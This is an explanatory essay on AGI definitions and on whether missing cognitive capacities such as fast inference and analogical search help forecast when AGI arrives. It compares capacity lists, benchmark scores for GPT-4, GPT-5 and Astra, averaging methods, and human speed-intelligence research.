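# Whether cognitive capacities such as fast inference and analogical search bear on AGI timelines

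## What AGI, a cognitive capacity and a timeline are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, still hypothetical on most accounts, that could do about as wide a range of mental work as a person can. A narrow AI, by contrast, might play chess and do nothing else. Some people forecast when AGI will arrive by naming something that human minds do and current AI systems do badly, then estimating how long engineers will need to supply it. The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce*, for instance, holds that language models lack the human ability to pick up new analogies quickly, and treats this as one reason to doubt that AGI is close. The two abilities that matter most for such arguments are fast inference, which is roughly reaching a usable conclusion quickly, and analogical search, which is finding a helpful past case in memory when nobody has pointed to it.

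### What people mean by AGI

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Shane Legg co-wrote, Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in a 1997 paper on security, and Legg coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The term's meaning has changed since then. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026), Musser reported OpenAI's claim that AGI may have arrived, or may be about to arrive, with its new model Astra. He added that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years earlier, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Most definitions in use are cognitive, economic or based on impact.

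A cognitive definition compares the system with a human mind. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...", where versatility is breadth and proficiency is depth. They leave out physical abilities such as motor skill. They also warn that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that the results do not directly predict automation.

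Any such comparison needs a human reference group. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that an earlier DeepMind framework used people skilled at the work in question, and reserved the label "competent AGI" for a system that beats half of them. The second standard is much higher, since a system could draft contracts better than nine adults in ten but worse than nearly every lawyer.

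Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *AGI* by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that forecasters often use a more exact threshold, the point at which AI could automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers have adopted it. Such definitions track something society cares about and can measure, but they are a poor guide to whether a system matches human cognition. A system can displace a worker because it is cheap and easy to copy, even if it doesn't think as well as a person. It can also match human cognition in areas where nobody pays for labour.

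An impact definition defines AGI by its effects on the world. *Views on when AGI comes* defines it as something that has very large effects in much the same way humanity does, by working out how to work things out and using the results to build powerful artefacts. Holden Karnofsky's related term, "transformative AI", means AI that can cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Todd points out that a transformative system need not be very general, since it might be superb at scientific research but unable to do most other jobs.

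A single system could meet these definitions many years apart. Suppose a company builds a system called Ledger (the system and the dates are invented). By 2032 Ledger can do the work behind more than half of all wages better and more cheaply than people, steering robots where a job needs hands, so it meets the economic definition. Its makers achieve this by collecting thousands of hours of recordings for each occupation and retraining Ledger every quarter. But anyone who teaches Ledger a card game has to teach it again the next day, which is not true of an educated adult. Ledger therefore doesn't meet the cognitive definition until 2036, when engineers find a way for it to retain what it learns. Meanwhile, firms hand over work slowly, and laboratories and power stations take as long to build as before. The world's rate of technological progress doubles only in 2045, which is when AGI arrives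 on an impact definition. Forecasters who had predicted 2032, 2036 and 2045 could all claim to have been right. If Ledger had learned like an adult from the start but cost more per hour than one, it would have met the cognitive definition first.

The report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when society measurably changes. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it.) In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the old gaps may not hold for AI. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI, unlike the first atomic bomb,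 would neither be obvious when it arrived nor change the world at once.

Unless otherwise stated, "AGI" below has its cognitive definition, an AI system that matches the range and level of an educated adult's cognitive abilities. Under this definition, showing that a system clearly lacks a human cognitive capacity is enough to show that it is not AGI. An economic or impact definition requires further evidence that the work, or the effect on the world, depends on the missing capacity.

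### Capacities, tasks and mechanisms

A cognitive capacity is a general ability of a mind, such as remembering or reasoning, that many tasks draw on. Finding the fault in a car engine, for example, is a task that draws on memory of earlier faults and reasoning from symptoms, among other capacities. Researchers have published several lists of the capacities that general intelligence is supposed to need, and the lists disagree in places.

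A capacity also differs from a mechanism, the machinery that produces it. The distinction goes back to the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that one can describe what a system computes separately from how it computes it. An abacus and a pocket calculator follow the same rules of addition, though one uses beads and the other uses circuits. Burnell and colleagues adopt Marr's distinction and classify AI systems by what the systems accomplish, which avoids assuming that a machine's memory works like a brain's. A person remembers a client's complaint through lasting changes in the brain, whereas an AI system might look it up in a file of notes. If both retrieve the complaint when it matters, both have the capacity for memory in this sense.

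In practice, it is harder to separate what a system can do from how it does it. Burnell and colleagues imagine a test of memory for historical events in which the AI system may search the internet. The system would score well, but the test would then measure its ability to search. They offer no general solution. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools. They prefer to judge a whole system, including its tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together.

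Performance on a task is therefore uncertain evidence about a capacity. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust broad tasks because a system may get through them by "compensatory strategies", using a strength in one capacity to make up for the lack of another. They prefer small tests, adapted from those psychologists give to people, that each target one narrow ability. Inferring failure at real work from a weak capacity is, for now, just as uncertain. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long, multi-step jobs, which is plausible, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate such links empirically.

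### How a language model learns and runs

The systems at issue in most current forecasts are language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training begins with an enormous collection of text. At each position, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. In symbols, training reduces the sum, over all the text, of

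−log p(next token | the tokens before it)

which is zero where the model was certain and right, and large where it gave the true token little chance.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that predicting the next word is a special skill because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Joscha Bach, another of Musser's interviewees, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet. These claims are compatible, since the first is about how much a model can eventually do and the second is about how efficiently it learns. A forecaster who counts missing capacities has to decide whether learning from little data is one of them.

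Post-training follows the main training. In this stage, developers refine the model for particular purposes, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that a program can verify. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific review of that name, reports that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training.

From then on the weights normally stay fixed, whatever the user types. When somebody uses the model, it computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can draw only on what its weights store and what fits into its context window, the text and other input that it can use at one time. Inside that window it can do something close to learning. If a user gives it a few words in a made-up code, with their meanings, it may decode the next one. Once those examples drop out of the window,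 the model loses what it took from them, unless the surrounding software has saved notes and feeds them back in. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only in training or in this temporary way, and that a robust system should also be able to acquire and retain knowledge over time.

An ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of computing for each token, whether it is naming the capital of France or proving a hard theorem, so it can do little work on the theorem if it answers at once. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Developers train such models, largely on problems with checkable answers, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps go into the context window, where later steps can build on them or correct them. A difficult problem may take many thousands of tokens, so the user waits longer for the answer.

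The word "inference" causes confusion because psychologists and engineers use it differently. In psychology, an inference is a conclusion that somebody draws, and Burnell and colleagues use the word that way when they define reasoning. Engineers use it for running a trained model, as opposed to training it, whatever the model produces. When engineers make inference faster, they usually get more tokens per second out of the same model through better chips or software. Psychologists use "fast inference" to mean that a person quickly sees what follows. A reasoning model on excellent hardware can be fast in the engineer's sense and still need ten minutes to reach a conclusion that an expert reaches at a glance.

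### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Its most informative form is a probability distribution, which gives the chance that AGI will have arrived by each year. The median is the year in which that chance reaches 50 percent.

*Views on when AGI comes* suggests one way to build such a distribution. If AGI still needs k new ideas, and these turn up one after another at random at an average rate of r per year, the wait follows an Erlang distribution with a mean of k/r years. For illustration, if three ideas are missing and one is discovered every ten years on average, the mean wait is 30 years, the median is about 27, and the distribution peaks at 20. The middle 80 percent runs from about 11 years to about 53. The distribution has a long right-hand tail because the wait cannot be shorter than zero and has no upper limit. Since nobody knows k, the essay suggests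 blending several such curves, then stretching the result to allow for how many people do original research. That number depends largely on social factors, and the essay describes its value in 15 years as unknown.

Ord (2026) argues in *Broad timelines* that one date is a poor summary of a curve like this. His main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, which peaks in 2028 and has its median in 2030 but gives at least a 10% chance to dates after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five.

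A median forecast is even less useful without the definition of AGI behind it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". The two targets sound similar, but the medians are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues list this gap among the survey's framing effects, so part of it may come from the wording of the questions rather than settled views about machines. A headline that gave either year as the date when researchers expect AGI would be misleading.

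Someone who reasons from missing capacities seems to be estimating k. But supplying one capacity might take several new ideas, or none beyond those engineers already have, and counting the missing capacities doesn't tell us r. So does knowing which capacities are missing tell us anything about the date?

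## Which capacities general intelligence is said to need

Counting the capacities that AI systems lack requires a list of the capacities that general intelligence needs. Hendrycks and colleagues published a list of ten in October 2025, and Burnell and colleagues published a different list of ten in March 2026. The 2025 list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which uses the statistics of test scores to sort human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones.

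### How test scores become abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, g (for general intelligence), contributed to all the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the later evidence. The pattern appears in many populations and with many sets of tests, and one weighted sum of the scores typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation among people.

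The more specific abilities come from what g leaves unexplained. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is

score = (loading × g) + remainder

where the loading is a number that shows how strongly the test depends on g. If g is all that two tests have in common, and all the quantities are on a standard scale, the correlation between the tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a general-knowledge quiz has one of 0.7. The two should then correlate at 0.56. If they actually correlate at 0.75, they share something besides g. Across dozens of tests these surplus correlations form clusters, and psychologists treat each cluster as a broad ability. John Carroll's 1993 survey of such studies set out a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and narrow ones, such as induction, at the bottom.

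Carroll built on Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallised and fluid ability. Crystallised ability is the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired, such as knowing the capital of Mongolia. Fluid ability is the ability to solve problems which that knowledge doesn't answer, such as working out which shape is missing from a grid of abstract shapes, since few people have the answer in memory.

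Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition, and say that almost all major individually administered intelligence tests now follow it, openly or not. But the theory identifies abilities from correlations between test scores, so a test that every adult passes can't reveal an ability, however essential it is. If everyone were equally good at finding useful analogies in memory, for example, the correlations would not reveal that skill, even if AGI needed it.

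Researchers have also long disputed whether the factors correspond to anything in the head. Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small processes, and that overlap between the samples is enough to make the scores correlate. On either view, CHC theory describes how people vary, and treating it as a list of a mind's components is a further inference.

### Ten abilities and one score

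Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from the broad abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, give each a maximum of ten points, and count a total of 100 as AGI. They published scores for two of OpenAI's language models.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
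| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Stably acquiring new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Reaching stored knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
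| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

This is a jagged profile, meaning that some abilities are far above human level and others are far below it. The table shows only how far abilities fall below human level, because scores stop at ten. A system that matches a very good student in mathematics would get the same full marks as one that outdoes professional mathematicians.

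The weights inside each ability are debatable too. Transcribing speech is worth four points, while planning and adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback) are worth one point each. GPT-5 got all four points for speech and none for adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable. They also expect people to grade systems by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so two graders could reach different totals for the same model.

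In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' framework still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so its total of 57, measured in 2025, is a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

The number of capacities GPT-5 was missing depends on how finely the list divides them. Of the ten headline scores, only memory storage is zero. But the ten abilities divide into 47 separately scored parts, and GPT-5 has a zero in 18 of them, including rhythm, visual reasoning and seven of the ten sub-tests of speed. Someone who assumed that each missing capacity needs one new idea, and that such ideas arrive once a decade, would expect to wait ten years on the first count and 180 on the second, though the model is the same.

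The scores also depend on whether workarounds count. Developers give a model a very long context window to make up for its poor memory storage, or connect it to a search engine because it misremembers facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and warn that people who mistake them for real breadth may misjudge when AGI will arrive. By the standard of Burnell and colleagues, a workaround that did everything memory does would count as memory, so the objection holds only if workarounds fall short in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they do, because long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

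### Ten faculties and a profile

Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking, as when a student realises that she hasn't understood a page. Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal, and include planning and holding back a habitual response. Two other faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic eight.

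The two lists divide up cognition quite differently. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the 2025 score, whereas in this list it is one kind of reasoning and one kind of problem solving. Social cognition is a whole faculty in this list. In the 2025 score, the ability to work out what others are thinking is worth two points under reasoning, and other social skills come under knowledge and vision. Metacognition has no entry of its own in the 2025 list, so a system that never noticed its own errors could lose points for the errors but not for failing to notice them.

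The DeepMind researchers propose to test a system in three steps. Evaluators first give it a broad set of tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, and plot the ten percentages as a cognitive profile.

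Scoring against people in this way can greatly change how a result is interpreted. A system that answers 90 percent of the questions on a memory test correctly would be near the bottom of the human range if nearly everyone in the sample gets 98 percent. The 2025 scores come with no such sample, and Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts in general for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

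Burnell and colleagues profile three hypothetical systems in their paper. One scores below the median person on some of the ten faculties, one scores above the median on all ten, and one outscores everyone in the sample on all ten. Profiling a real system would have required tests that were not available in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and say that many of the good tests are public and so may have leaked into training data. They were working with academics to build private tests.

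### Where fast inference and analogical search fit

The two lists disagree on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as one of their ten abilities, so a system that does simple tasks slowly can lose a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list of ten faculties. They accept that speed is partly cognitive, since it depends on how a system approaches a problem and how well it connects the problem to what it knows. But speed also depends on hardware and on the network, so they recommend measuring it across all ten faculties instead. They still think it matters, because a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time, and a program that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

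A forecaster who says that AI systems lack fast inference is therefore describing a missing ability according to one list and slow performance according to the other. Better chips might increase the speed without any new idea about minds.

Neither list has a separate entry for judging hard cases quickly and well, a familiar mark of human expertise. A chess master who sees the right move at a glance is using amortised inference, answering at once from what earlier learning has stored. The 2025 list defines on-the-spot reasoning as solving problems that habits and learned schemas cannot solve alone, which excludes the chess master's judgement. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning. The speed tests cover only simple tasks.

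Analogical search has none either. An example would be a hospital manager who is struggling with a queue and remembers how an airport sorts luggage, though nobody mentioned airports. The closest skill on the 2025 list is retrieval fluency, the ease of producing ideas and solutions from stored knowledge. It is worth six points, and GPT-5 scored four. But a typical task is to list as many uses of a pencil as possible, so the system is told what to search for. Induction, which requires a system to discover an underlying rule, is worth four points, and GPT-5 scored two. Induction is closer to noticing a shared structure, but the system is given the examples. On these definitions, a system could apparently reach 100 without ever having recalled a useful case unprompted.

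The appendix of the DeepMind paper comes closer to including analogical search. Burnell and colleagues list analogical reasoning as one of five kinds of reasoning, and describe it as identifying similarities between situations and using them to draw conclusions about the less familiar one. That covers analogical mapping, where both situations are already given. They also list retrieving relevant knowledge as a step in problem solving, and give "analogous episodes" as one example of such knowledge. This example is the closest match for analogical search on either list, but it is one ingredient of one step of a composite faculty, so a low score for problem solving would not show whether analogical search was the cause.

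Neither list gives analogical search a main entry, but this is only weak evidence that the skill is unimportant. The 2025 list misses whatever its underlying statistics miss. Analogical search is also harder to test than fluency, which a tester can measure in a minute, because the test has to give people a useful memory and then avoid hinting at it.

### Whether AGI needs what people have

On a cognitive definition, if people have a capacity, it follows almost automatically that AGI needs it. The fact that people have a capacity is much weaker evidence that a mind needs it to be broadly capable. An educated adult who has been deaf from birth would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, but she reads, signs, and holds down a profession, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. An adult who could form no new memories would lose the same number of points and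 would struggle to live alone. Both capacities are normal in people, and each is worth a tenth of the score, but far more abilities depend on memory than on hearing.

Machines may reach the same result as people by another route. A language model receives text directly as tokens, so it can read without being able to see, whereas people must take in text through another sense, usually sight. Burnell and colleagues think it possible, "even likely", that some aspects of human cognition are not relevant to artificial systems. They also point out that machines have abilities people lack, such as perceiving distance with laser pulses. But they hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. These positions are consistent if each faculty is broad enough for many different mechanisms to supply it. It is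 less safe to assume that a machine needs a particular capacity when that capacity is narrow.

For any capacity, a forecaster has to ask what else fails without it and whether anything could replace it. They can use a list of human abilities to find capacities to consider, but the list isn't enough to answer these questions.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

A vocabulary test of a few dozen words is a good measure of a person's cognitive ability because researchers have found that people who know those words tend to know many others and to reason well. A language model has been trained on dictionaries, so its vocabulary may be no guide to how well it reasons. GPT-4 scored eight out of ten for general knowledge and zero for reasoning, a combination that would be very unusual in a person.

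Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 language models and found a strong general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in test results. They preferred to say it measured achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled crystallised ability and they saw little evidence of fluid ability.

Krakauer asked how such a factor has changed over time. He treated 39 models, released from 2019 to 2025, as if they were people sitting 14 tests, although 58 percent of the scores were missing. For the 19 models with complete results on a core set of five tests, one weighted sum of the scores captured 90 percent of the variation, far more than in people. This is partly because later models did better than early ones across the tests, which makes any two tests correlate. After he subtracted the average improvement over time, the figure was 77 percent.

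He then grouped the models by period, using four tests that covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The general factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent in the next half-year, and 64 percent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer concludes that AI is diversifying into a "society of minds" rather than converging on one general ability.

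The evidence for that decline is weak. The last group contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. When he added models one at a time in order of release, the general factor on the same four tests never fell below 90 percent. Saturated tests may also exaggerate the decline, because when every new model scores above 90, small chance differences determine the ranking.

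Krakauer also reports that once he removes the general factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but much of the negative correlation follows from arithmetic. All five tests depend on the factor about equally, so each model's leftover scores must sum to roughly zero, and five quantities that sum to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −1/4. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

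A strong general factor would be useful to forecasters, since it would suggest that improvement in one ability usually comes with improvement in the others. But it would not show that models have every capacity that general intelligence needs. For example, none of the five core tests measures whether a model remembers what it learned days earlier. If every model lacked that capacity completely, their scores for it would all be zero and would correlate with nothing, yet the five tests could still show a nearly perfect general factor.

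### Checking a claim that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. It compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. These tests have little in common. Nilsson's is about employment, Wozniak's is about making coffee, and Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage list ten very different tasks, of which a system should manage at least eight.

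ARC-AGI-3 tests learning on the spot by putting a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to discover both the goal and the rules. Astra scored 62.7 percent with standard software connecting it to the test, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. With the adapter, it also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. So GPT-5's score of zero for adaptation, from only a year ago, isn't evidence that current systems can't work out unstated rules. The difference between Astra's two scores suggests that much of what looks like weak reasoning can come from losing track of earlier reasoning.

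ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and AGI Society adds that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. It also objects to pooling results from different systems. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, so it can't be credited to Astra.

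AGI Society judges that no generally accepted test of AGI exists, and more results may not produce one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform educated adults on many cognitive tasks. It checked the claim against several families of definition. The claim passed the standard based on task performance, but failed the psychometric standard and one based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The paper's only author did all the scoring himself, but the exercise shows how the same facts can support opposite verdicts.

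### How to combine uneven scores

Even people who agree on the tests have to decide how much a strength can offset a weakness. With each ability rescaled to run from 0 to 100, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary mean is 57, but their geometric mean is 0 because it is calculated by multiplying the scores together, and the score for memory storage is 0.

The geometric mean is zero only because GPT-5 scored exactly 0 for memory storage. If a slightly more lenient grader had given it a 1, the geometric mean would jump to about 39, while the ordinary mean would rise by a tenth of a point. If an improved system scored 30 for memory and the same in everything else, the ordinary mean would rise from 57 to 60, and the geometric mean from 0 to about 54. The same improvement in memory therefore looks like a minor upgrade by the ordinary mean, but most of the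 progress needed to reach AGI by the geometric mean.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that ordinary averaging overstates progress because abilities depend on each other. In people, for example, limits on working memory can hold back reasoning. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here the s values are the scores and n is how many there are. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. The further p falls, the more the weakest scores dominate, until the result is simply the lowest score. Fourati declines to choose a single p. He averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1, and replaces any zero with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works. GPT-4 then gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24. (He reports an ordinary mean of 58 for GPT-5,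 one point above the original total.)

Fourati's case against simple addition is sound, but his figure of 24 deserves less confidence. It depends on the range chosen for p and on the size of the tiny number. His geometric mean for GPT-5, for instance, is 16, but an exact calculation gives 0 and a floor of one point gives 39. Fourati supports the figure of 24 by saying it is close to the scores of GPT-5 versions on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. Those scores were roughly 10 and 18 percent. But percentages on unrelated tests have no common scale, and the puzzles don't test long-term memory, the weakness that lowers his figure. The same method gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 67 percent on a different collection of 17 tests. Fourati himself says that no such percentage can measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover all the essential faculties.

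No averaging formula can show which weaknesses are crippling. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 in total but zero for memory storage, and they say the total would hide a kind of amnesia. A person who scored zero for auditory processing and full marks for everything else would have the same ordinary mean, 90, and the same geometric mean, 0. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, which at least lets readers see which ability is missing.

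The right rule for combining scores depends on what a forecaster means by AGI. On a cognitive definition, a system has to reach the standard in every ability, so its lowest score determines whether it qualifies, regardless of its strengths elsewhere. The DeepMind profile that beats the median person on all ten faculties follows this rule. Fourati's measure suits a forecaster who treats generality as a matter of degree and wants to penalise imbalance without letting a single zero reduce the overall score to zero.

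An economic definition has to add successes across jobs and, usually, multiply success rates within a job. A system that can do all the bookkeeping but none of the nursing has still automated the bookkeeping. But if a task has five steps that must all go right, and the system gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the task only 59 percent of the time. If it can never do one of the steps, it never completes the task unless the employer gives that step to a person or reorganises the work.

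If AGI is defined by its impact, many of the ten scores may not matter. A system with no musical ability could still transform scientific research, so the relevant score is its lowest among the abilities that research depends on.

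## Fast inference, as speed and as quick judgement

GPT-5 can write a page faster than anyone can type one, but it scored only three points out of ten for speed on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, the same as GPT-4 two years earlier. This is partly because most of the speed tasks have little to do with writing. People also call a mind fast for different reasons, because it gets through many steps per second, because it needs very few steps, or because it learns with little practice. Each kind of speed has a different bearing on when AGI will arrive.

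### Quicker steps, fewer steps and less practice

When somebody works through a problem one step at a time,

time to answer = number of steps × time per step

Execution speed is how many steps or words a system completes per second, so raising it reduces the time each step takes. Amortised inference, or answering from stored learning, reduces the number of steps. Learning speed is not in the formula because it concerns how much practice the system needed before anyone asked the question.

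Fast inference, in the sense that matters here, has to produce usable conclusions. A mathematician might read and talk slowly, yet prove in three weeks a theorem that has defeated her colleagues for years. She has no stored answer, and her steps are no quicker than anyone else's. A timed test might rate her as ordinary, though her colleagues would not. By contrast, a man who answers every question within half a second but is usually wrong lacks fast inference in this sense. So does a small language model on excellent hardware that can produce pages of confidently worded nonsense.

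A chess master who sees the right move at a glance has neurons no faster than a beginner's. He skips most of the calculation because thousands of games have taught him which moves suit which positions. If the rules changed so that bishops moved like knights, he would lose much of this advantage and have to work through the moves. He may also have been a slow learner. A child who reaches his strength in half as many games learns faster than he did, even if she spends five minutes on every move.

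Better chips would help only some of these minds. A machine that reasoned like the mathematician would finish in days instead of weeks. A machine that reasoned like the fool would reach wrong answers sooner, and better chips would not give a machine the master's judgement if it lacked it.

### Speed and intelligence in people

Psychologists have long suspected that intelligent people have faster brains. *Binet's Error* describes the research programme that took up this idea in the 1970s. Researchers gave people tasks so easy that everyone could get them all right, and found that the time people took correlated with their IQ. They supposed that everyone was running the same mental program, but some people had a faster processor. The main rival theory holds that people differ in how well they control their thinking.

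*The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) reports how reaction time correlated with intelligence scores in 2,196 people from the west of Scotland, aged about 30, 50 and 69. In the simple task, participants pressed a button as soon as a zero appeared on a screen. In the harder task, they pressed the button that matched whichever of four digits appeared. The correlation for the simple task was −0.27 at age 30, −0.30 at 50 and −0.32 at 69. For the four-choice task it was −0.44, −0.47 and −0.53. The correlations are negative because shorter times go with higher scores. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at age 50 the four-choice task shares about 22 percent of its variation with intelligence scores. That is a large share for such a simple task, but many people with slow reactions could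 still have high intelligence scores.

The intelligence test also allowed only ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each, so it rewarded speed directly. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* reports correlations of −0.17 to −0.36 between general processing speed and fluid ability, and notes that time limits may have inflated them. But the speed of people's physical responses does not fully explain the link. Ritchie, Tucker-Drob and Deary (2014), in *A strong link between speed of visual discrimination and cognitive ageing*, measured how efficiently 628 people in their seventies took in what they saw, regardless of how fast they could respond. The correlation with intelligence was 0.46.

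The link reverses when the problems get hard. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) analysed results from 1,176 young adults who had solved up to 24 pattern puzzles, in order of increasing difficulty and without a time limit. People with higher general intelligence gave correct answers faster than others on the first eight puzzles, but more slowly on the remaining sixteen. Schirner and colleagues compared times on each puzzle separately, and so ruled out the possibility that high scorers had slower averages only because they got as far as the hardest puzzles. Luck may still account for some of the reversal, because low scorers probably guess more often on hard puzzles, and a quick, lucky guess counts as a fast correct answer.

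Schirner and colleagues also built computer simulations of 650 of the participants' brains. The more synchronised the activity in different regions was, the longer the simulated decision circuits gathered evidence and the fewer mistakes they made. This is only a candidate mechanism, but it fits the case of the slow mathematician. Schirner and colleagues add that when people train their processing speed, they do not get better at tasks they have not practised, which counts against the idea that speed makes people intelligent.

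These correlations don't show that a faster machine would be cleverer. Speed and ability may go together in people because something else, such as a healthy brain, improves both. Age affects both in Der and Deary's data. When they pooled the three age groups, the four-choice correlation was −0.58, stronger than in any single group, because older people were both slower and lower-scoring. With a language model, engineers can change speed alone. Running the same weights on a chip that is twice as fast produces answers of the same quality in half the time. The answers improve only if the model uses the saved time for more steps.

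### The hundred-step argument

Neurons work on a scale of milliseconds and computer components on a scale of nanoseconds, about a million times faster. Yet people recognise a face or understand a short sentence in under a second. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Jerome Feldman concluded from this that if each step takes a neuron around ten milliseconds, a mental act that takes a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* calls this hundred-step rule a major constraint on any computational model of behaviour, and contrasts the brain with the best AI programs of the time, which needed millions of steps and were much less general.

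The rule limits how many steps can happen in sequence, not how many can happen at once, so a brain with roughly a hundred billion neurons can still do an enormous amount of work in each step. The same short timing also means that one neuron can send another only a few bits of information, too few to transmit complicated structures. The knowledge must therefore lie in the connections, which is where the word "connectionist" comes from.

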